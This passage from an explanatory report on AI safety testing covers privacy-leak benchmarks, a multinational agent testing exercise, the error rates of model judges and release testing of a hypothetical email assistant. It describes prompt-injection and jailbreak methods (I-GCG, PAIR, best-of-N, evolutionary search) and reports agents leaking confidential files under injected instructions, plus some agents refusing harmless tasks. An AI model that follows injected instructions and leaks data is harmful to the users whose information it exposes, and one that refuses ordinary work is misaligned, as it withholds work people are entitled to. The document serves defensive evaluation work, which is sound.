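*PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for systems that serve several users through several agents, shows why this wider search matters. With strong privacy instructions, adding a memory reduced inappropriate sharing in messages between agents from 9.9% to 6.4%, so a tester who checked only the messages would have recorded an improvement. But across the whole system, violations of the limits on who could see information rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the instructions, because much of the information had moved into the memory.

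Even an assistant with a single user can share information in the wrong place. CIMemories, a benchmark for assistants with long-term memory, uses invented profiles with more than 100 personal details each and labels which details are appropriate for each task. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) explains that using someone's medical history in a loan application would count as a violation. It also warns that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can make this problem worse. The company should repeat its context tests after fine-tuning the assistant, even if the training data contained nothing confidential.

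Violations also build up as an assistant handles more tasks. *It Takes Two* (2026) used CIMemories to measure the share of personal details that a small model had leaked at least once. After 48 tasks, the share was about 26% for the original model and 21% for a version trained with an existing privacy method. The paper's own training method kept it below 5%. Testing one task at a time would miss most of this growth.

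### Marker search or judge

To catch copies of the confidential file that a marker search misses, a judge needs the file, the outgoing message and a list of who is allowed to read the file. Without that list, it can't distinguish a leak from a legitimate message to a colleague.

| Outgoing message | Marker search | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file, sent to an outsider | Detects it | Should detect it |
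| File without the line containing the marker | Misses it | Should detect it |
| Summary of the file | Usually misses it | Should detect it, but can make mistakes |
| Encoded copy of the file | Misses it | May miss it |
| Public information that is also in the file | No alarm | May raise a false alarm |
| Whole file, sent to a colleague entitled to read it | False alarm unless the tester checks the recipient | Should pass it |

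An invented fact can make both checks more useful. The tester might add a sentence to the file saying that a fictional supplier will charge £4,173,000. A summary that drops a random string could still keep the price, so the tester can search for the number in several formats. The tester can also ask the judge a narrower question, such as whether the message reveals the supplier's price.

Suppose the company runs the assistant 1,000 times on a varied set of injected emails. The marker search finds eight leaks. The judge flags 30 other messages, and a human reviewer confirms that 12 of them are leaks. The company now knows of 20 leaks, or 2% of runs, whereas the marker search alone would have given a rate of 0.8%. The true rate could be higher, because the judge may also have missed some leaks.

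### The joint testing exercise

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 exercise in which AI safety institutes and other public bodies from eight countries and the European Commission compared model judges with people on leakage tasks. They tested two unnamed models as agents on fraud and leakage in nine languages, using simulated tools. Two other models judged the agents' full trajectories, and human annotators labelled the same ones.

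Each language had 79 leakage tasks. In 29, the user asked for something harmful, such as another person's chat history. In 25, a harmless task led the agent to text containing an injected instruction. The other 25 were ordinary requests that were ambiguous or risky, such as sending information to one of several people with the same name, or posting a file of tweets, one of which contained a password.

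The agents passed about 35% of the leakage tests overall. The other 65% included leaks, but also cases where an agent refused a harmless task or couldn't carry out an ordinary request for technical reasons. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed for such technical reasons. A company that wants to know its leak rate has to count leaks separately from other failures.

The Japanese team published pass rates for the English tasks from its own annotators and from one of the model judges:

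| Type of leakage task | Agent A, people | Agent A, judge | Agent B, people | Agent B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 31% | 45% | 10% | 35% |
| Injected instruction | 84% | 28% | 4% | 20% |
| Ambiguous or risky request | 68% | 68% | 28% | 72% |

The judge wrongly passed the agents on some tasks and wrongly failed them on others, which almost hid a clear difference in safety between them. The percentages imply that people passed agent A on 47 of the 79 tasks and agent B on 11. The judge passed agent A on 37 and agent B on 33.

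Agreement also depended on the language. On leakage tasks in French, the two judges disagreed with people on 20% and 34% of verdicts, about twice as often as on fraud tasks. The rates were 25% and 52% in Hindi, and both were about 45% in Kiswahili. Some disagreements arose because a judge misread the purpose of a task or passed an agent that had begun to carry out a harmful request. In other cases, people disagreed among themselves, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. For the email assistant, the company should settle such questions before testing and give its annotators and its judge the same rules.

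Exact matching also caused a failure in this exercise, when an agent in a Hindi task translated names into English and a tool required an exact match. A leak test that searches for a planted name could miss a leak if the assistant translates the name, so a number or random string is a safer marker when the assistant works in several languages.

An agent can also pass more tests because it is less capable. Agent B's pass rate on leakage tasks was about eight percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. Many more of its tool calls failed in Farsi, so the Canadian team suspected that it was worse at following injected instructions in that language. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

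Each agent attempted each task only once in the main exercise, so the results are weak evidence of how often any one task would lead to a leak. With 25 tasks in a category, one different outcome changes the pass rate by four percentage points.

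## Checking the judge and reading an attack success rate

In the joint testing exercise, a model judge's mistakes nearly hid a clear safety difference between two agents. A tester can measure how often a judge misses real failures and how often it flags harmless outputs, then calculate how much these errors distort a result.

### How judge errors change the measured rate

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge catches. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the rate that such a judge will report on average, where α is the true failure rate:

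measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose the email assistant leaks the confidential file in 0.1% of runs, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. In 10,000 runs, the average result is:

| | Runs | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Real leaks | 10 | 9 |
| Harmless runs | 9,990 | About 100 |

The measured rate is about 1.09%, eleven times the true rate, and only about 8% of the flagged runs are real leaks. More runs would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct the overestimate.

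A judge can also make the rate look too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that false positives and false negatives cancel out only when the true rate is FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is about 9% for the judge in the example. That judge will overstate the leak rate of any assistant that leaks less often than this and understate it for any that leaks more often.

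### Correcting the rate

Solving the formula for α gives a correction:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

It is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In the example, (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) gives the true rate of 0.1%.

A tester has to estimate the TPR and FPR from outputs that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. If m is the measured rate over n outputs, and people have labelled h harmless outputs and f failures, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

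[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − α)² FPR(1 − FPR)/h + α² TPR(1 − TPR)/f] / (TPR − FPR)²

The correction becomes unreliable when the TPR is close to the FPR, because the denominator is then nearly zero and a small error in any of the estimates becomes a large error in the result. If the two rates are equal, the judge's verdicts contain no information about failures.

The correction is also nearly useless for rare failures, even with a good judge. Suppose people label 200 harmless messages and the judge flags two of them. The exact 95% interval for the FPR runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%, so the corrected leak rate could be anywhere from zero to about 1.1%. At the upper end of the FPR interval, the formula gives a negative leak rate, which Lee and colleagues replace with zero. Reducing the typical error to half of the true leak rate of 0.1% would take about 50,000 labelled harmless messages.

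With that many labels, a tester might not need the judge. Lee and colleagues compare using a fixed number of human labels to correct a judge that scores an unlimited number of outputs with estimating the rate from the labels alone. Their formula implies that a judge with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1% has no advantage when the true rate is below about 1%. In their test on people's preferences between chatbot answers, none of seven judges did better than the labels alone.

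When leaks are rare, it takes less work to use the judge as a filter. A person can read the 109 flagged messages and discard the false alarms, leaving the nine real leaks. To estimate how many leaks the judge missed, the tester can show it 100 messages that are known to leak the file. If it catches 90, the tester can estimate that there were about ten real leaks in total. This works only if the known leaks are about as hard to recognise as the real ones.

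### Equally unsafe systems can get different scores

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time. The judge is right about 80% of each system's outputs, yet it reports failure rates of 46% and 60%. Those figures imply the following error rates:

| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| System B | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% |

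Correcting each measured rate with that system's own TPR and FPR gives 50% for both systems. But pooling the labelled outputs and using the average error rates for both systems gives 38% and 62%, which widens a false gap from 14 percentage points to 23.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure in real data. Judges marked two models' answers to biology exam questions. For one judge, the difference between TPR and FPR was 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. A correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. The same arithmetic applies when a judge marks attacks instead of exam answers. Fiedler recommends measuring TPR − FPR separately for each model before trusting any correction.

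Lee and colleagues point out that a tester can reuse a judge's error rates when the true failure rate changes, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether an output is a failure. Attack outputs often break this condition. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work by Andriushchenko and others, who noticed that their judges often mistook one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same work, changing the judge reversed the ranking of Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A rule-based judge gave them attack success rates of 24% and 40% respectively, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

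The judge's error rates can also differ between attacks on the same system. For example, an attack that adds gibberish to a prompt may produce a garbled reply that the judge wrongly counts as harmful.

### How accurate judges are on attack outputs

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared several older judges with the majority vote of three experts. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 88% of the time. A rule that searches for refusal phrases flagged 23% of harmless outputs, and a small classifier missed 74% of jailbreaks.

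The results in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) are much worse. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models and had people label 6,642 outputs that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed with the judge on only 1,437 (22%). On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four other judges were right only slightly more often than chance. Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. On replies to plain harmful requests, for example, one classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model.

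Those figures overstate the judges' overall error rate because the researchers labelled only outputs that a judge had already flagged, which left out most of the obvious refusals. The judges were also specialised classifiers from 2024, and a current frontier model might do better. But flagged outputs make up an attack success rate, so a high error rate among them still matters.

Using several judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In the paper, when all the other judges were wrong about an output, the remaining one was right as little as 17% of the time. On some behaviours, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong.

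Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, measured how much the choice of judge matters with newer models. They attacked Qwen2-7B-Instruct with several methods and changed only the judge model, keeping its instructions the same:

| Attack | Judge: Qwen 3.5 9B | Judge: Ministral 3 8B | Judge: Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG, a gradient search | 6% | 10% | 88% |
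| PAIR, repeated rewriting by a model | 8% | 68% | 84% |
| PAP, one persuasive rewrite | 0% | 2% | 64% |

The judge also took part in each attack, so part of the difference may come from better or worse attacks. All three judges are small, and Davis and colleagues did not test whether larger ones disagree as much. Even so, on this evidence, two attacks can't be compared if they come from papers that used different judges.

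Davis and colleagues propose giving the judge an easier question than whether a response fulfils a harmful request. A model reads only the response and writes down the request it seems to answer. The program then makes five similar but different requests as decoys. For each decoy, a model decides whether the reconstructed request or the decoy matches the original request, or whether neither does. The response counts as a jailbreak if the model picks the reconstruction in most of the comparisons.

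With this method, the reported rate for I-GCG ranged from 36% to 48% across the three judges. The method almost never counted a refusal as a success, but it missed many real jailbreaks. Davis and colleagues warn against using it alone to certify that a model is safe. A tester could adapt the method to the email assistant by showing a model only the outgoing message and asking what the fictional supplier charges. If the answer matches the invented price in the file, the message has leaked that price.

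Judges can do much better when they assess an agent's actions. It is usually clearer whether an agent clicked a button than whether a paragraph gives harmful help. *VPI-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on agents that operate a computer, checked judges against human labels on 100 records of agent runs. The judges' majority vote matched the human labels 98% of the time on whether the agent had attempted the attacker's task and 95% of the time on whether it had completed the task.

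### Many attempts multiply false alarms

An attack success rate usually counts a goal as met if the judge flags any of the attempts at it. This gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If it flags 1% of harmless outputs, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 392 harmless outputs is

1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 98%

A false positive rate of 0.1% still gives a 32% chance of at least one false positive during the search. The real figure may be lower because errors on similar outputs are often correlated. Even so, a judge that seems accurate on single outputs can be useless for judging a long search.

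*A Coin Flip for Safety* found this effect in best-of-N, an attack that can try up to 10,000 small random variations of a prompt. On one of the models, best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged outputs that were really harmful.

The problem can get worse when an attacker uses the judge's score to improve its attacks, because the attacker may learn to produce outputs that the judge wrongly scores as harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human ratings of harm did not rise consistently as the attacks progressed. Using one judge to guide the search and another to count successes helps only if they make different mistakes. When Chouldechova and colleagues used a selection model and a final judge trained in the same way on different data, the reported success rate fell only modestly.

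The simplest precaution is to keep searching after the first flagged output. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each goal, since they are less likely to all be false alarms. For the email assistant, a person should then read them, because a judge that misclassifies one message will probably misclassify similar ones.

### Success rates that measure different things

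Even a perfect judge would not make all attack success rates comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for a new treatment and three-year survival for the old one. The new treatment could look better just because its survival was measured over a shorter period.

One of their examples is a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and others, which reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own attack on Llama 2 13B Chat and 0.31 for GCG, a well-known gradient search. Huang's attack sent each harmful request under 49 combinations of sampling settings and drew eight responses with each combination, for 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most harmful response, and the judge assessed that one. For GCG, the researchers ran 500 optimisation steps and then judged a single response.

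So 0.89 is roughly the chance that at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while 0.31 is the chance that one response succeeds. A request that works on 1% of attempts would almost always count as a success under the 392-response rule. The comparison doesn't show which attack is better. A fairer comparison would also have given GCG 392 attempts, using the different prompts it produced during its 500 steps.

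Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the original paper's claim that the sampling settings made Llama 2 less safe. They drew 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under every combination of settings. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature.

This happened because higher temperatures spread the successes over more requests. If 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the others never do, the single-response rate and the best-of-49 rate are both 20%. If every request instead succeeds on 20% of attempts, the single-response rate is still 20% but the best-of-49 rate is nearly 100%. In the experiment, many requests became less likely to succeed at higher temperatures, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

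Chouldechova and colleagues also questioned whether elaborate jailbreaks work better than repeating a plain request. A large comparison by Chu and others had allowed 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per request but plain requests only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the plain requests had a success rate of 0.31. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, the rate rose to 0.83. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 0.88, and most of the others were below 0.6.

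The 0.83 and 0.88 come from different judges, so the small gap between them means little. False alarms may also have inflated the 0.83. At an FPR of 1%, 50 attempts would produce at least one false success on about 39% of the requests that never really succeeded. But the same would be true of the jailbreaks, which also had about 50 attempts. A new attack should at least beat plain requests repeated the same number of times and scored by the same judge.

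Many of the 160 requests were not harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two. The original study reported a success rate of over 0.80 in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but that rate is weak evidence about safety if most of the answers were harmless.

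Llama 2 and the other models in these examples are several generations old, so their attack success rates are not evidence of how safe current models are. But a test of a 2026 model could contain all the same measurement errors.

### Checking what the system did

A tester can often check the state an agent leaves behind, such as its outgoing mail, instead of judging its text. AgentDojo does this, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used AgentDojo's checks to apply the same rules to 13 models, based on their tool calls and the resulting state. This approach also suits ordinary quality tests. For example, *NOMOS* (2026) describes τ-bench as scoring customer-service agents by fixed checks on the final state.

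Some goals still require a judgement about text. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, limits the judge's role. Ordinary code checks the tool calls and sent emails. If the content matters, the code extracts one field, such as the body of the emails sent to a particular person, and a judge model answers a yes-or-no question about it. The judge never sees the rest of the run, so a polite refusal or a suspicious remark elsewhere can't influence it. The code runs the judge three times and takes the majority answer, which reduces random errors but not consistent ones.

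For the email assistant, the code would first check whether a message went to an outside address, then search it for the marker and the invented price. The judge would read only messages that went outside but contained neither. The judge would then have fewer harmless outputs to flag wrongly, and the tester would not count a leak that the assistant described but never carried out.

State checks make mistakes too, mostly by missing attacks that partly succeed. *AgentArmor* (2025) gives an AgentDojo example in which the attacker wants a copy of every unread email. If the agent sends all but one, the check records a failed attack. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) examined 127 failed injections against email agents. In 16 of them the agent completed only part of the attacker's task, and in another 14 its behaviour did not match the predefined success check, so some of these injections could still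 have harmed a user.

If a state check never raises a false alarm, its FPR is zero and the measured rate is TPR × α. The measured rate is then too low, but every recorded success is real. A tester can find out what the check misses by reading a sample of the runs it passed. It also helps to record stages, such as opening the file, copying part of it and sending it, instead of a single yes or no.

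A broken check can make an unsafe system look safe. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, a check that crashes counts as false, so an attack could be recorded as unsuccessful because the leak check crashed. The tester should count crashes separately and run each check once on a planted leak to confirm it works.

### Labelling samples and rerunning findings

If a judge is unavoidable, people need to label a sample of its verdicts for each system and each type of attack. The sample should include outputs that the judge passed as well as those it flagged. Labelling only flagged outputs, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, shows how many of them are real failures but not how many failures the judge missed.

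If failures are rare, a random sample of outputs will contain few of them, so the tester may have to add known failures to measure the TPR. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the labels between failures and harmless outputs. For the email judge, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, the rule suggests labelling about 29 harmless messages for every leak, because uncertainty about the FPR affects the result far more than uncertainty about the TPR.

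The labellers also need a definition of failure. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an output could count as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not work. That rule makes sense for testing whether a model refuses, but not for measuring how much practical help an attacker gets.

The attack behind each important finding is also worth rerunning. Rerunning it on the system gives an estimate of the elicitation probability, while asking the judge about the same output again shows only whether the judge is consistent. If an injected email works on 2% of attempts, there is a 67% chance that 20 reruns will produce no leak, so failing to reproduce a leak doesn't disprove one that the outgoing mail confirms.

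### What a report has to state

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define attack success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. They recommend defining what the rate is meant to measure and reporting the judge's accuracy for each system and attack. For a reader to use the rate, a report needs to give:

- **Failure:** the exact definition, including how the testers treated partial successes and borderline cases.
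- **System:** the model version, prompt, tools, filters and sampling settings, with the date of the test.
- **Goals:** how many attack goals there were, where they came from and whether meeting them would really cause harm.
- **Attacker:** the method, what the attacker knew and how much computing power or how many queries it could use.
- **Attempts:** how many each goal allowed, whether one success was enough, and the result for plain requests with the same number of attempts.
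- **Judge:** its version and instructions, whether it also guided the attack, and its TPR and FPR for each system and type of attack, with the number of human labels behind them.
- **Counts:** the number of attempts, flagged outputs, confirmed failures and technical errors, with a confidence interval that allows for errors by the judge.

Testers should also publish the verdict on each attempt where they safely can. Readers could then calculate the per-attempt rate and the at-least-once rate for any smaller number of attempts, and compare the result with a test that used a different limit. They usually cannot do this from a single percentage.

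A tester who only wants to find and fix bugs does not need most of this list. One leaked file in the outgoing mail proves that the assistant can leak files, whatever the judge's error rates. The full list matters when someone uses the attack success rate to claim that one system is safer than another, or that an update has reduced the risk.

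## Choosing and combining the methods before a release

A company with a limited budget must decide which tests to run after every change to the email assistant, which to run overnight and which to save for the days before a release. The choice depends on what the company can conclude from each method when it finds a failure and when it finds none.

| | Fixed assertion | Statistical assertion | Red-team generation | Adaptive evaluation |
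|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inputs | The tester, in advance | The tester, often by sampling from a collection | A model or program that follows the tester's instructions | An automated attacker that learns from the system's responses |
| What a failure proves | The system broke the rule on this input | The pass rate is probably below the requirement | At least one of the generated attacks works | At least one attack within the budget works |
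| What a clean result proves | The system followed the rule once | The failure rate on inputs like these is probably below a stated limit | This generator found nothing | This attacker found nothing with this budget |
| Cost | One run per test | Tens to thousands of runs per claim | Often thousands of runs, plus the attacker and judge models | Often hundreds of runs per goal, plus the attacker and judge models |
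| Repeatability | Exact for ordinary code, but not for a model's output | Good, unless the true rate is close to the limit | Saved attacks can be replayed, but a new batch will differ | Poor, because two searches can find different attacks |
| Main blind spot | Inputs and failures that nobody wrote down | Inputs unlike those in the sample | Ideas that the generator rarely produces | Routes and techniques that the attacker doesn't try |

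The table assumes that the judge's verdicts are correct. Testers can also combine the methods, using generation and adaptive search to find inputs and assertions to check the model's behaviour on them. For example, a tester can take an email that an adaptive search found, run the model on it 500 times and report the email's success rate with a confidence interval.

### No comparison at equal cost

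Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives all four methods the same budget on the same system, so we don't know which finds the most failures for a given budget. Zymet and colleagues came closest by giving random attack generation and their bandit the same number of attempts, but their experiment covers only part of the table.

The master's thesis *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (Jannawar, 2026) used a fixed library and an adaptive search on the same three targets: a basic system, one with stronger defences and one that retrieved documents. The library held 279 prompts drawn from hacking contests, a red-teaming competition and published research. The search was evolutionary; it altered prompts, kept those with the highest scores and altered them again. It broke all three targets within three to five generations, including systems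 that had resisted the whole library.

This agrees with the larger studies of adaptive attacks, but a count of generations doesn't show how the two methods compare for the same number of attempts, so some of the gain could have come from trying more often. Avoiding a refusal also made up 30% of the search's score and leaking information only 25%, so an attack could score fairly well without leaking anything. A fair comparison would run both methods at the same total cost, including the attacker and judge models, and count the distinct failures that a person had confirmed.

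### Taking the email assistant through a release

The quickest and cheapest tests should run first, to avoid spending time and money on a long search of a version that fails a two-second check. In July 2026, the software company Red Hat described such a schedule for agents. Tests with a mocked model run at every proposed code change, while tests of the live agent run every night because they are too slow and expensive to run each time.

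The fixed tests of the email assistant's harness run at each change. They cover the permission check on every route out of the company, the access rules for the confidential file and the marker search. These tests should give the same result every time, so a single failure can block the change automatically.

The nightly tests apply statistical assertions to the real model. They might check the priority labels against a θ of 0.85 and run each saved attack 149 times. With 20 saved attacks, that is 2,980 runs for the attacks alone, which would cost $149 a night at an illustrative five cents per run. A sequential test can stop early when an attack clearly works.

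The nightly tests should run even when the product's code has not changed, because its behaviour can still change when the provider releases a new version of the model or somebody updates the documents that the product searches. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, lists instability under change as one of six categories of risk.

Red Hat's example settings are too weak to detect rare leaks reliably. Red Hat runs each query eight times by default and might require the agent to choose the right tool in 85% of runs. Seven correct runs out of eight would pass, although the Wilson interval for that result is 53% to 98%. An agent that chooses correctly only 70% of the time would pass about one night in four. This may be tolerable for tool choice, because a real decline will show up over several nights. But if an email leaks the file on 2% of attempts,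 eight runs will miss the leak 85% of the time. Red Hat warns that its pattern-based safety checks are only a starting point and that agents in production still need red teaming.

The expensive work comes just before the release:

1. Freeze the model version, prompt, tools and filters. Write down the attacker's budget and the results that will block the release.
2. Have a model fill a grid of attack routes and goals, to find out which combinations already have a working attack.
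3. Run adaptive searches on the routes that could do the most harm, and run the same search on a copy of the assistant without its defences.
4. Have a person confirm each finding, then repair the cause.
5. Repeat the fixed checks, the saved attacks and the searches on the repaired version.

If the assistant fails the 12th of 30 planned searches and the developers repair it, they have to start the count again, even if the release date is close, because the 11 clean searches are evidence only about the old version. Thirty searches of 800 queries each cost $1,200 at five cents a query, not including the cost of the attacker model. That is about the cost of eight nights of the saved-attack tests, so a company would not run the searches after every change.

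Liang proposes that the release report for a high-risk system should also list known blind spots, any waived requirements and a justification for every change to a threshold. Requiring a justification is sensible because lowering θ from 0.999 to 0.99 lets the company release an assistant that leaks ten times as often.

### Turning an attack into a regression test

Suppose the search finds an injected email that makes the assistant leak the confidential file. To write a regression test that should fail if the weakness returns, the tester first has to measure how often the email works on the unrepaired assistant. If it leaks the file in 10 of 500 runs, the estimated leak rate is 2%, and at that rate 149 runs have a 95% chance of including at least one leak. If all 149 runs are clean after the repair, that is evidence that the repair reduced the rate, because an unchanged 2% rate would produce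 this result only about 5% of the time.

The 2% is uncertain, because the exact interval for 10 leaks in 500 runs goes from about 1% to 3.6%. If the true rate was 1%, 149 runs would catch an unrepaired assistant only 78% of the time, and the tester would need 299. A partial repair that cuts the rate from 2% to 0.2% would still pass the 149-run test about three times in four.

If the developers repair the harness, the tester can turn the same attack into a test that needs only one run. The tester records the tool call that sent the file and scripts a mock model to return it. The test passes if the harness refuses the call. If the developers changed only the prompt or the model's training, the test will still fail, because the harness would still send the file whenever the model made that call. The failure is a reminder that they have made the leak rarer without blocking it.

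The regression suite should also contain rewordings of the email, because a repair may stop only the original text. Running ten rewordings 15 times each takes about as much compute as running the original 149 times. If each rewording still causes a leak in 2% of runs despite the repair, the chance of seeing at least one leak is again about 95%.

### Why old attacks stop being informative

Developers repair the weaknesses that saved attacks expose, train the model on those attacks or add filters that recognise them. Each repair raises the pass rate on the suite, whether or not it stops attacks worded differently. After a year of such repairs, a perfect pass rate mostly shows that the old ones still work. The company needs to know that, but the pass rate is poor evidence of how the model will handle new attacks. A public suite may be uninformative from the start, as AgentDojo's fixed attack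 was against GPT-5 Mini.

Held-out attacks can show whether a repair works against attacks other than the ones that prompted it. The tester withholds these attacks from the developers and uses them only to measure the repaired system. If the assistant resists the known attacks but fails on the held-out ones, the repair was too narrow.

It is better to hold back whole attack techniques than a random selection of attacks. The model that Samvelyan and colleagues retrained resisted almost all the held-back prompts but was still vulnerable to a new search. The held-back prompts came from the same kind of search as the training prompts and probably resembled them. If a company has 60 attacks that use 12 techniques, a random third will probably include few techniques that the developers haven't seen. Holding back all the attacks that use four of the techniques is a harder test.

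Held-out attacks also become less useful with repeated use. Once developers have read a failed case and fixed its cause, that case belongs in the regression suite. Liang calls for rotating the held-out sets for this reason, and a new search can supply the replacements. Reporting only the overall failure rate keeps a set useful for longer, though developers can still try one version after another until the rate improves.

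Ordinary tests also become outdated. Red Hat notes that a test's expected tools and answers need review whenever developers add a tool, rewrite the prompt or switch models. It advises against building a large set of such tests for an agent that changes every week.

### A quality gate in use

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano's study of a marketing assistant, follows one set of release tests over four weeks. Each merge of new code into the main branch triggered a run of a question bank, which grew from 59 to 133 scenarios. They included ordinary requests, conversations with several turns, questions about features that don't exist, and attacks such as prompt injection. The gate then compared five measures with fixed requirements:

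| Measure | Requirement | Average over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a fault | At least 80% | 97.9% |
| Context kept during research conversations | At least 90% | 100% |
| Response time that 95% of replies stay within | Under 15 seconds | 11.5 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 97.1% |
| Evidence cited where the task needs it | At least 80% | 96.4% |

The gate promoted a build if it met all five requirements and rolled it back if any measure fell below 70% of its requirement. The engineers decided anything in between. In the first two of the 38 runs, the assistant cited evidence in only half the cases that needed it, and the gate rolled the build back. The other 36 runs ended in promotion.

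The gate can therefore catch a gross fault, but there is little evidence of its wider value. Maiorano reports that the full gate let no severe failures through, while a gate without the evidence measure would have let two through. But the comparison counts as severe failures only the two builds that the full gate had rolled back, so the full gate could not have missed any.

Removing the safety score would not have changed any decision. In the published results, it was 97% in all nine runs with 59 scenarios and 96% in all eight runs with 106, although the assistant was changing throughout. The safeguards may have been stable, or the tests may have been unable to detect a change, and the study's results can't show which.

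The safety requirement is also too loose for a confidential file. It applies to an average over different questions and allows 5% of tests to fail, so a suite of 20 or more safety tests could pass even if one attack worked every time. The rollback threshold for safety is a 66.5% pass rate, so the gate would hold a build that failed 30% of its safety tests but not roll it back.

Two people who reviewed 60 cases agreed with the gate on 67% and 63% of them, which is little or no better than chance. Part of the reason is that 16 of the 20 cases the gate had marked as failures were too slow, which nobody can see by reading a reply. The gate took a median of under seven minutes to run, and each extra scenario added about six seconds. At that rate, the email assistant's 2,980 nightly attack runs would take about five hours. Maiorano acknowledges that he did not compare the gate with other methods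 on the same budget.

### What official guidance asks for

Guidance published in 2026 differs mainly in how much it covers attackers. OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, published its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* in October 2026. The manual is about attacking the system and divides the work into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the places an attacker can reach, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. Persistence matters for the email assistant if one injected email can corrupt its memory and affect later sessions.

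NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the draft that was open for comment in July. Under that draft, testers were to report attack success and false positive rates, turn successful attacks into regression tests and pair each confirmed exploit with a way to detect it. The draft also listed pass@k, which usually means that at least one of k attempts succeeds, though Red Hat uses it for the share of k runs that choose the right tool. An attack that works once in eight attempts is a success under the usual definition but would score 12.5% if counted Red Hat's way.

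In its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asks developers to identify the relevant risks and set thresholds, test the whole product and its components, and then decide whether the results are good enough. It recommends fixed benchmarks for known risks and red teaming for blind spots, with repeated runs on at least part of the test set. It also recommends having human experts check a sample of an automated judge's work. IMDA sets no universal pass mark because a medical product needs a stricter one than a general enquiry service.

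The kit's suggested sample sizes are better suited to an initial check than to supporting a security claim. IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. By the rule of three, 50 prompts with no failures are still consistent with a failure rate of nearly 6% at 95% confidence, and 200 with a rate of 1.5%. According to a footnote, detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts. The usual formula gives about 92,000. At that failure rate, 10,000 prompts would have only a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

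NIST's draft AI 800-2 is narrower and covers automated benchmarks, with practices for defining the objective and choosing a benchmark, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST says these tests can't meet every objective and that it expects to write guidelines for other kinds. NIST's separate work on statistical models helps with confidence intervals. In August, NIST (2026) released another draft, AI 200-2, for organisations that want to build their own evaluations. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the draft sets out a four-stage method that can combine several kinds of test.

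International guidance has a similar gap. The July practices of NAAIMES (2026), a network for AI measurement and evaluation, leave out red teaming, including automated red teaming. They also leave out the evaluation of agents, although many of the practices apply to it. A company could carefully follow the NIST draft and the NAAIMES practices without testing its email assistant against attacks. OWASP's manual is better for finding attacks, NIST's work is better for the statistics, and IMDA's kit is the most useful for planning a release.

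### Limits enforced in code

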